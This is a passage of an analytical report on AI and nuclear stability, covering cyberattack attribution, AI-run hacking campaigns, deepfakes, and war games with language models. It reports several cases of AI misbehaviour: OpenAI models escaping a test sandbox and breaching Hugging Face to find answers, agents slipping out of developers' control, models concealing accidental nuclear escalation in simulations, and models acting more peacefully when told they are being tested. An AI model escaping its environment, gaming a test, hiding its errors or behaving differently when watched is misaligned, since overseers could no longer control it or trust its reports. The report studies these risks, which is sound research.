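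Horowitz predicts that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI, because they have less to gain from speed. He thinks North Korea or Pakistan could be more tempted by automation than the United States would be. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly operate on its own. Authoritarian leaders may also want automation because it would reduce their dependence on soldiers who might disobey.

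The slow progress with AI that Scharre and Depp describe in American nuclear operations is consistent with this prediction. But they attribute it to other priorities, not to confidence in American submarines, and priorities can change quickly. The Defense Innovation Unit announced its plans for AI in missile warning less than three months after they wrote. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. That rules out a fully automatic warning but allows software to prepare most of what the president hears.

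SIPRI's argument is a harder problem for Horowitz's theory because it applies even if AI stays out of nuclear systems. A country with safe submarines can keep AI out of its nuclear command and still build conventional forces that make a weaker rival doubt its own second strike. The rival then has more reason to take the risks that Horowitz describes, and a mistake by the rival would endanger both countries.

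The danger of faster decisions also depends on launch plans. SIPRI expects it to be greatest where forces are ready to fire within minutes, as in the United States and Russia, and lower in countries such as India that usually store warheads apart from their launchers. The United States is among the countries most confident in their submarines, but it keeps the option of launching its silo-based missiles under attack, so a president could still have only seven minutes to decide, based on a computer's assessment.

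## How AI changes the search for the attacker

A cyberattack has no trajectory to trace, so investigators combine weaker clues. They compare the attackers' programs with those from earlier attacks and try to find out who rented or controlled the servers. They look for habits, such as the language of notes in the code, the hours the attackers worked and the mistakes they repeated. They also ask who would have wanted to attack the victim. Intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages and informants' reports.

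### The clues that AI weakens

Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that the more of an attack AI carries out, the fewer clues tie a person to it. If Russian and Chinese hackers have the same model write their code, the code is less useful for telling them apart. An attacker could also tell a model to imitate another group. Whoever forged the clue pointing to North Korea in the 2018 Olympics attack left a mismatch that researchers found by hand. AI might help a forger avoid such mistakes.

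Investigators have also long treated sophistication as a sign that a state is behind an operation, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that sophistication is no longer a reliable guide. It had found criminals, a lone activist and a state espionage operator each running campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic found that how well users organised the AI's work, rather than their technical skill, now separated the most dangerous from the rest.

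As an invented example, suppose states carry out 20% of attacks, and 80% of their attacks are highly skilled, compared with 5% of everyone else's. A highly skilled attack then has an 80% chance of being a state's work. If AI raises the highly skilled share of everyone else's attacks to 50%, that chance falls to 29%. An investigator who still assumed 80% would be far too confident, and would tend to blame governments for attacks by others.

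AI can leave traces in the attack code it helps to write. In May 2026 Google's researchers inferred from the structure of a criminal group's code that AI had probably helped to write it, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). But such a clue does little to identify the attacker, because millions of people use this type of software.

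### Attacks run largely by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at times performing several operations a second. The operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The operators had to check Claude's work because the passwords it reported sometimes did not work.

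Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). It did not publish its evidence. It described the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, but ten months later it considered those qualities unreliable evidence. Anthropic may have had better evidence in its account records, which outsiders cannot check.

Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed the main cases of 2026:

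| Operation | What AI did | Who was behind it, according to investigators | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against Ukraine and European governments | Ran most stages, and rebuilt programs that security software had detected | An operator linked to the Russian state | Language, methods and choice of targets |
| Espionage and a search for software flaws | Kept working while the operators were away | Chinese speakers, including two undergraduates | Personal details of the operators |
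| Data theft and extortion | Did nearly all the work of taking login tokens from over 40 organisations in 34 hours | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Shared methods and aims |
| Attacks on French websites | Ran every stage | Russian speakers; no group or state named | Russian notes in the code |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Ran every stage | Unknown until OpenAI came forward | OpenAI's admission |

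For the Russian case, Anthropic wrote only that its findings were consistent with public reports linking the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group. The second case is harder to interpret. One of the students was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company, and the group scouted foreign government networks and collected military documents. But all the victims of the intrusions its members carried out by hand were in China. Anthropic called the operation espionage without saying that any government had ordered it. A foreign ministry that saw only the scouting of its own network might well have blamed Beijing.

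Google's analysts believe the attacks on French websites were the first that AI carried out from start to finish without human involvement. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the attribution to Russian-speaking hackers rests on Russian-language comments in the code. Many people outside Russia speak Russian, and anyone can have a model write comments in it, so the evidence is weak and Google was right not to name a country. The technology is also moving quickly. As of September, Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

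Other attackers have been even faster. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes criminals who ran a mass hacking campaign in six hours. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that attackers compromised three servers at an internet provider within 13 minutes. Microsoft linked that attack to a tool called CyberStrikeAI. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) had reported the same tool in another campaign two months earlier, so finding it on a network is weak evidence of who put it there. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), Switzerland has confirmed five attacks with AI agents, and four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure.

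Stolen AI accounts have created a new kind of false trail. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist used stolen access keys for a month and mixed this traffic with that of the keys' owners. An AI company that checked its records would at first have found only the customers whose keys the activist had stolen.

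### An attack that nobody ordered

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network over a weekend. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion in detail, but Hugging Face did not know who was responsible or which model they had used. It reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

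OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI ordering the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the models were taking an internal test, escaped its closed environment, and targeted Hugging Face because it was a likely place to find the answers. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, but the two companies at first gave different accounts of how the models had got in. The Record says it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's own investigation.

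Hugging Face, the victim, had to act before it knew of OpenAI's role, which it learned only in the week of the announcement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* notes that a company may have to notify clients, insurers and the police before it knows whether a criminal, a state or a laboratory test was responsible.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which three of its models broke into three websites during testing (Asharq Al-Awsat, *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*). California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company had told officials it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

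If a government's AI agent did the same to a rival, investigators could correctly trace the attack to that government and still be wrong about whether anyone had authorised it. German bombers caused this kind of error when they hit London by mistake in 1940. Their commanders could ask the crews what had happened, but a government might not know that its agent had attacked anyone. The threat of retaliation can't deter an attack that nobody decided to make, though it gives governments a reason to contain their agents and to keep quiet if one does attack. OpenAI's admission led to a lawsuit, but a government that admitted that its agent had broken into a nuclear warning network would risk a military response.

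International law offers a partial answer. A state is generally responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible for a private company's actions mainly when it instructed, directed or controlled them. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* examines how such rules apply to military AI. For an escaped agent, much may depend on two tests in International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026): whether the harm would have occurred without the state's conduct, and whether the state could have foreseen it. OpenAI called its incident "unprecedented", but after the cases of 2026 another developer could not easily make that argument. The law can settle who should pay for the damage, perhaps years later, but in a crisis the victim would need to know within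 hours whether the intrusion was the start of an attack.

### Fabricated evidence in a crisis

Even without AI, false reports have reached senior officials in nuclear-armed states. In 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened a nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. According to the Modern War Institute, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious, and the exchange ended there. The fake article attributed the threat to an Israeli defence minister who had left office months earlier, so a few minutes of checking would have exposed it.

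During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a realistic fake video made with AI (a deepfake) showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Some Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. Indian television channels also falsely announced that the Indian navy had attacked Karachi and that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest. After the ceasefire, Pakistan's deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, quoted a fabricated newspaper front page in parliament to praise his country's air force.

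At least one fake from the conflict reached a senior decision-maker, but there is no public evidence that any of them influenced a decision to use force. Pakistan's commanders could find out whether Karachi was under attack without relying on television. A forgery about the enemy's intentions would be harder to disprove, because there would be no physical site, such as a port, to inspect. Both governments' private briefings remain secret, so leaders may have believed some fakes for a time without outsiders knowing.

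The record from other wars is similar. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), a *Foreign Affairs* essay reproduced by QOSHE, cites a 2022 video in which Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and a 2023 fake in which Vladimir Putin appeared to declare full mobilisation. Zelenskyy quickly denied making the statement, and Ukraine's soldiers did not surrender. AI-generated footage of bomb damage and downed aircraft drew millions of views during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, but again had no known effect on either government's decisions.

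Fakes could also make people doubt genuine evidence. If a leader appeared on video to explain that a launch was an accident, the other side might think the video was a deepfake. A message sent over a secure hotline would be harder to fake.

### Two rivals who blame each other

In a summary for the Modern War Institute, Johnson argues that catalytic war should be taken seriously again because a third party could interfere with warning systems or spread false information while leaders were short of time and overloaded with data. He thinks an attack on warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups today, but that AI will make it easier.

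He also describes a "double-sided" attack, in which the third party attacks both rivals and leads each to blame the other. This gives the third party two chances to succeed. In an invented example, if each victim had a 30% chance of mistakenly retaliating against its rival and the two decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would retaliate would be 51%. The first reprisal would then seem to confirm the other victim's suspicion.

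But the two victims of a double-sided attack could discover it by talking to each other. They would learn that both had suffered similar intrusions at about the same time, which would be strong evidence of a third party. However, they would have to admit how badly the attacks had damaged them, and believe each other.

Johnson illustrates his argument with three scenarios, all of which he labels as fictional:

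- A non-state group deceives two nuclear powers with a false-flag cyber operation. One of them believes that the other is about to attack and strikes first.
- Someone floods social media with false satellite images of one country's mobile missile launchers. Its rival, unable to verify them, launches what it thinks is a pre-emptive strike.
- A state hires hackers to make a deepfake of another country's commanders planning an attack, then leaks it into the AI-assisted intelligence system of that country's rival. The rival strikes, and the victim escalates.

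He acknowledges that the second scenario could end peacefully if software exposed the forgery or the accused state reassured its rival through diplomatic channels.

The cases of 2026 support part of his argument, because they show individuals carrying out intrusions that once took a team. But those individuals broke into companies, websites and political parties, and there is no public case of anyone using AI to deceive a nuclear warning system. All three scenarios also require a government to decide that attacking first is better than waiting, and that decision is easiest to imagine in a country with a few vulnerable launchers.

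Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, go further in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* and warn that AI might make confident attribution impossible. It could help create weapons that are very hard to trace, such as advanced cyberattacks or diseases that take a long time to show symptoms, or it could produce disinformation that hides the culprit. The paper gives no estimate of how likely these possibilities are.

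### Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If a country came close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Governments would expect this and so would not try to build such AI.

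Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that the same logic could lead to war, because a government that expects a rival to gain complete dominance through AI has an incentive to go to war to prevent it. They still think carefully designed deterrence may be better than a race. Generous and colleagues add that nobody knows how far an attack on AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict, and they recommend agreeing on rules for such attacks.

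Covert sabotage is also difficult to attribute. Large AI training runs sometimes fail because of faulty chips or programming mistakes, so a developer might mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure, as Iran did with Stuxnet. The sabotage would then delay the project without deterring the developer from starting another. A developer that recognised the sabotage but blamed the wrong country might retaliate against a government that had done nothing. An escaped AI agent could also lead its victim to blame an innocent government. Hugging Face, which is based in New York, soon accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm by the intrusion, but a Chinese laboratory might have taken it for American sabotage.

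### How AI could help investigators

Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked requests to examine the attack code because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open model on its own computers. The analysis showed what the attacker had done and taken, but not who the attacker was.

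AI might also help investigators identify the attacker. Lohn expects it to search more data from more complex sources and assemble the clues into a case against one suspect. Governments could then respond soon after the attack instead of months or years later. Lohn notes that even if AI ran the entire attack, investigators could still use the motive, the ownership of the servers and the communications of the leaders who ordered it. Google found that automated attackers are faster but less stealthy and leave many traces, which may make them easier to study.

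AI companies hold a new kind of evidence, because attackers who use a hosted model send their instructions to the company that runs it. This is probably how Anthropic learned so much about the two students. Few earlier investigators had such a close view of an attacker's work. Companies will see less if attackers switch to models on their own computers, and the system behind the attacks on French websites already used both hosted and local models. A rival government also has little reason to trust an American company's account of records it cannot inspect.

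AI can make mistakes in an investigation just as it does in an attack. The model that falsely reported stolen passwords to its operators in 2025 could also invent a link between two pieces of code. The chatbot report about the Chinese ship shows how convincing such an error can look. Even accurate tools might not strengthen deterrence, since Baliga and colleagues found cases in which better attribution weakens it.

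### What would settle the question

The public cases cannot show whether attribution is getting better or worse, because companies choose which ones to disclose and often nobody confirms who was responsible. To find out, researchers would need to compare early attributions with the culprits later established by confessions, convictions or leaked documents, and collecting enough cases could take years. A standard statistical test would require about 200 cases from before the spread of AI and 200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%.

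An experiment would be quicker. One team could attack a closed test network while imitating known groups, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Analysts, some of them also using AI, would name a culprit and state their confidence after an hour, a day and a week. If AI on both sides led to more confident wrong answers in the first hour, it would make attribution more dangerous, even if the analysts had the right answer by the end of the week. If they reached the right answer sooner and knew when they were unsure, the optimists would have a strong case. The experiment would not include the secret intelligence that a government would also have.

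## What war games with people and language models show

No government has ever fired nuclear weapons on a false warning or at the wrong country, so researchers have to study such decisions through war games. Some researchers ask people to play a national cabinet. Since 2024, others have used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, instead. These games provide more evidence about how players act when they think waiting will hurt them than about how they act when they don't know who attacked them.

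### A crisis game with 580 people

A government that fears hackers could disable its nuclear command might be tempted to strike while it still can. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested this idea in a war game with 580 people in 115 teams. The players included military officers, officials, academics and students. Most were American, and about one in six had nuclear expertise.

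Each team of four to six people ran a nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. Each team wrote a response plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 kinds of action.

The researchers varied only which country could hack the other's nuclear command. They told some teams that the neighbour had a cyber weapon that would probably stop them from launching for an unknown length of time, and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. Other teams had the weapon themselves.

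| Who could disable the other's nuclear command | Teams on nuclear alert, first scenario | Teams using nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
| Both countries | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour | 28% | 0% |
| Neither country | 28% | 0% |

Fear of losing control did not lead to a first strike. In the teams that had only the weakness, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second thought it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, and some doubted that their own weapons would work. The teams with a cyber weapon were more dangerous because they were confident in it. More than 80% of them used it in the second scenario, often as part of a wider attack on the neighbour's nuclear forces. The samples are small, however. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 29 teams, and a result of zero in 29 is compatible with a true rate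 of up to about 10%.

Many teams dealt with the weakness in a way that could cause a mistake later. They gave junior commanders authority to launch, or planned to automate retaliation. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Under that order, a third country that hacked the network could set off a nuclear strike on the neighbour. (The Soviet Perimeter system at least required a nuclear explosion.)

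Schneider and colleagues did not vary the time available or the evidence about who was attacking. The two scenarios took about three hours, no live opponent responded, and every team knew which country was its enemy. But the briefing said that the victim of the cyber weapon might be able to trace it only in the long run, and many teams thought a covert attack on nuclear command was less likely to escalate the crisis than other options. Governments that expect attribution to be slow may therefore be tempted into intrusions that a victim could mistake for the start of a nuclear strike.

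### The first games with language models

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war gaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, also worked on the first of these studies to use AI players, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The study put language models in charge of invented countries. The five models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. Most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases a game ended with the use of nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

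Schneider then worked with Lamparth, Corso and colleagues on *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which national security experts and language models played through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. This comparison is especially useful because the main studies of 2026 had no human players.

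### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London ran 21 much longer games between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

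In 95% of the games, at least one player reached limited nuclear use or higher on the escalation scale, but a player deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Rivals de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

The 95% figure is a share of games, although AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". The two players made about 31 moves between them in an average game. Leaving out final turns, they reached that part of the scale in 28 of roughly 650 moves, or about 4%. Two of the higher options were also threats, not attacks.

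### What deadlines did

In nine games, the players knew of no deadline except a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the crisis ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 reached limited nuclear use or higher in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and chose a limited nuclear strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

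Payne ranked the options on a scale that ran up to 1,000. In the games with deadlines, GPT-5.2's average move rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's rose only from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell slightly. The deadline games also had more frightening stories, such as a plot to overthrow the government, so the deadlines may not have caused all of GPT-5.2's change.

These deadlines made waiting costly, as a nuclear warning can. A president facing such a warning also has less time to examine the evidence, but the deadlines did not reduce the time a model had to do this on each turn.

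One scenario resembled a missile warning more closely than the others. The briefing said that the rival was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that the side that struck first would probably survive. Claude, playing against Gemini, noted gaps in the intelligence and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. It later escalated and won. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. The briefing also said that success "requires decisive nuclear action", so Gemini may have partly been following the prompt.

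### How the models handled accidents

Any nuclear move, including a threat, had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the player who made the move received notice that the escalation was an accident. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. GPT-5.2 twice started an all-out nuclear war by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a more limited nuclear campaign in the other.

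No model told its rival that a move had been an accident, although the prompts raised the possibility. Some planned to exploit the confusion instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now believe GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably.

Payne reports that the rivals took accidents for deliberate aggression. He calls this an example of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. He quotes a few examples but doesn't count how often it happened. It also may not have been much of an error, because at least 85% of nuclear moves were exactly what the player had chosen. A rival with no other information would usually be right to assume that a move was deliberate.

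The models' silence about accidents is more worrying. Governments can be slow to admit accidents too, but after an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, India acknowledged the accident two days later. The game may have discouraged admissions, since a rival had no way to check them.

### How much depends on the question

Other studies from 2026 asked models single questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise a government in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They asked each model every version of a question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

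These results conflict with Payne's less than they seem to. If each player used nuclear weapons on 2% of its moves, and the moves were independent, about 47% of games as long as Payne's would include nuclear use.

The same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers but not in others. Models from 2024 were also inconsistent. Newer models can now predict a rival's moves and plan a deception over many turns, but the scenarios have changed too much since 2024 to tell whether models have become more or less warlike.

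On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Part of that gap may reflect real differences in the two countries' nuclear policies. For three of the eight models, the rate rose by four to eight percentage points when they were also told that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials wanted a strategic nuclear strike.

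A single sentence can also make models more cautious. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war in various circumstances. The average score was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when he added a sentence saying he was testing the models for alignment with human values, and every model's score went down. The wars were not explicitly nuclear, but the result suggests that a model's restraint in an obvious safety test is weak evidence of how it would advise a staff officer.

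Leo Keay supplied a language model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from games with people, and ran scenarios that included an American war with China over Taiwan. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, he reports that nuclear weapons tended to appear when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and that their use was usually limited. He gives no figures, which makes his results hard to compare with Payne's.

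### Would any leader listen to a chatbot?

Critics think these studies answer the wrong question. AI Frontiers argues that no political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgement. The evidence so far supports the claim that leaders would not hand over the decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear use, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for AI to make nuclear decisions.

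Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that war games exist to study human judgement, while games between models provide data about models. Schneider's own definition of a war game, given in an interview for the Hoover Institution, includes human players. Panda and Reddie also expect models to escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Far less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war.

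Payne's rules probably made the models more aggressive. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that learned to escalate under those rules was playing well, so its escalation is weak evidence of what it would advise a real president.

A model can influence a decision without making it. Jensen and colleagues oppose using language models for nuclear decisions, but point out that these models are entering defence work and may shape the assessments and options that reach leaders. The false chatbot report about the Chinese ship caused harm in this way, since nobody had asked the chatbot whether to board.

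This reply convincingly explains how AI could cause a mistake, but Payne's games do not show how likely that is. Jensen and colleagues came closer by asking models for advice, though nobody had to decide whether to take it. Panda and Reddie's point about the training texts is also a concern here, because a model that learned from those books may show the same bias when it lists options for a general.

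### Retaliation against the wrong country

None of these studies measured how often a player would retaliate against an innocent country. Payne's games had only two countries, so there was never any doubt about who had made a move, only about whether it was intended. Jensen and colleagues did not let models ask for more information, so the closest a model could come to waiting for better evidence was to choose "no escalation" or a threat.

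The game with human players is still useful evidence against the idea that a vulnerable government will automatically strike first. It also suggests that governments might respond to vulnerability in ways that make later mistakes harder to stop. The games with language models support a narrower warning that advice is a poor basis for an irreversible decision if it changes when the question is reworded or repeated.

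A direct test would need a third country, conflicting evidence about the attacker and a real time limit. Players would be able to wait, but at some risk to their own forces. Researchers would give an AI adviser to some teams of people and not to others, then count how often each group attacked an innocent country. The European Leadership Network has called for more games that study how AI influences people under pressure. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that not knowing how a rival's algorithms work makes escalation more likely, but only once the two sides are already fighting.

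## Proposals for protecting decision time

Governments have responded to AI in nuclear command mainly by promising that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Other proposals would change launch plans, communications, standards of evidence or warning software. They affect different steps between a sensor's first signal and a launch order, so a government that adopts one may still need the others.

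### Pledges of human control

In July 2022 Britain, France and the United States submitted a paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons. The three countries promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had made such a promise by June 2025. By a 2026 count, seven had.

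Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, proposes extending the Biden–Xi agreement to all nuclear-armed states, or having leaders make separate statements if a joint one is too difficult. Horowitz supports a wider agreement of this kind because it would restrict automatic triggers and "dead hand" systems. An error in an algorithm would then be less likely to lead straight to a launch.

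The Biden–Xi wording applies only to the decision. The 2022 wording also covers the information behind the decision, but "involvement" could mean only that an officer approved a computer's assessment. If warning software wrongly reported an attack and a president with seven minutes to respond ordered retaliation, a human would have made the decision, so the government would have kept the Biden–Xi promise. People also made every decision when American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

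SIPRI argues that AI increases nuclear risk more by undermining the conditions people need to exercise judgement than by removing people. Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto said in November 2026 that governments in a crisis would have to interpret their own complex software as well as their rivals' intentions (Karim, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). Daryl Kimball warns in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that speed could also weaken human oversight of the plans behind a decision. He quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. The Biden–Xi promise does not restrict such uses.

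Horowitz points out that states unsure of their second-strike capability, which have the most reason to automate retaliation, may refuse to sign. Governments that do sign could break the promise secretly. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but neither could check whether the other had complied, and crews could have restored the targets within minutes.

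Even so, a promise that rivals can't verify can influence a government's own officials and legislators. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. SIPRI suggests a more practical safeguard, which is to require approval from several people at critical points before any nuclear use. In France, Russia and the United States, the leader alone can order a strike. Additional approvals would take time, so they would be hard to combine with a plan to launch within minutes.

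### What followed at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December 2025. It calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not on their own start a decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the Biden–Xi statement, it expresses concern about "shortened action and response windows", but it doesn't specify how much time leaders should have.

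The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, although its text cites promises three of them had made. No nuclear weapons state voted in favour, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). American diplomats objected to a broader resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). They may have had the same objection to the nuclear resolution. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

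The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members took up the subject at their review conference in April and May 2026. The first draft of the final document called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that some governments wanted the document to mention decisions on nuclear use explicitly, and some wanted more about AI in nuclear command. The final draft left out AI in nuclear command. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the language in earlier drafts.

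The conference then became the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. The main reason was a dispute over Iran, not AI. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

At a meeting on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons under a separate treaty called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. These states have been willing to promise human control but have resisted letting others make those promises binding. A month earlier, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) had called for agreements that would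 turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

### Ending reliance on launch on warning

A government that gave up launch on warning would retaliate only after nuclear explosions had confirmed the attack. This would give an American president hours or days to decide instead of about seven minutes, far more time than any improvement in warning software could provide.

A president could remove the option from the war plans while keeping the missiles ready to fire. Engineers could also make a quick launch physically impossible, for example by taking warheads off the missiles. William Perry, a former US defense secretary, went further and proposed scrapping the missiles in silos. Since 2007, a group of countries including New Zealand and Switzerland has called at the United Nations for lower alert levels.

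France has no policy of launching on warning and no capability to do so, according to SIPRI. Since 1998 Britain has kept its patrolling submarine at several days' notice to fire. Both rely on submarines, so they lose little by waiting. The United States has been more hesitant. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack, but he kept the option.

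Opponents fear that an enemy would be more tempted to attack the silos if it expected the missiles to stay in them, but destroying the silos would not save the attacker from devastating retaliation. The United States has about 400 silo-based missiles with one warhead each. An attacker with accurate warheads could destroy nearly all of them by aiming two at every silo, but this would use about 800 warheads. By public estimates, each American missile submarine carries roughly 80 warheads, so eight submarines at sea would still have about 640.

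This reply assumes that the submarines stay hidden and can receive orders. It is less convincing for a country with few submarines, or one whose command posts would not survive an attack. A government that wanted to wait would therefore need to protect its communications as well as its weapons.

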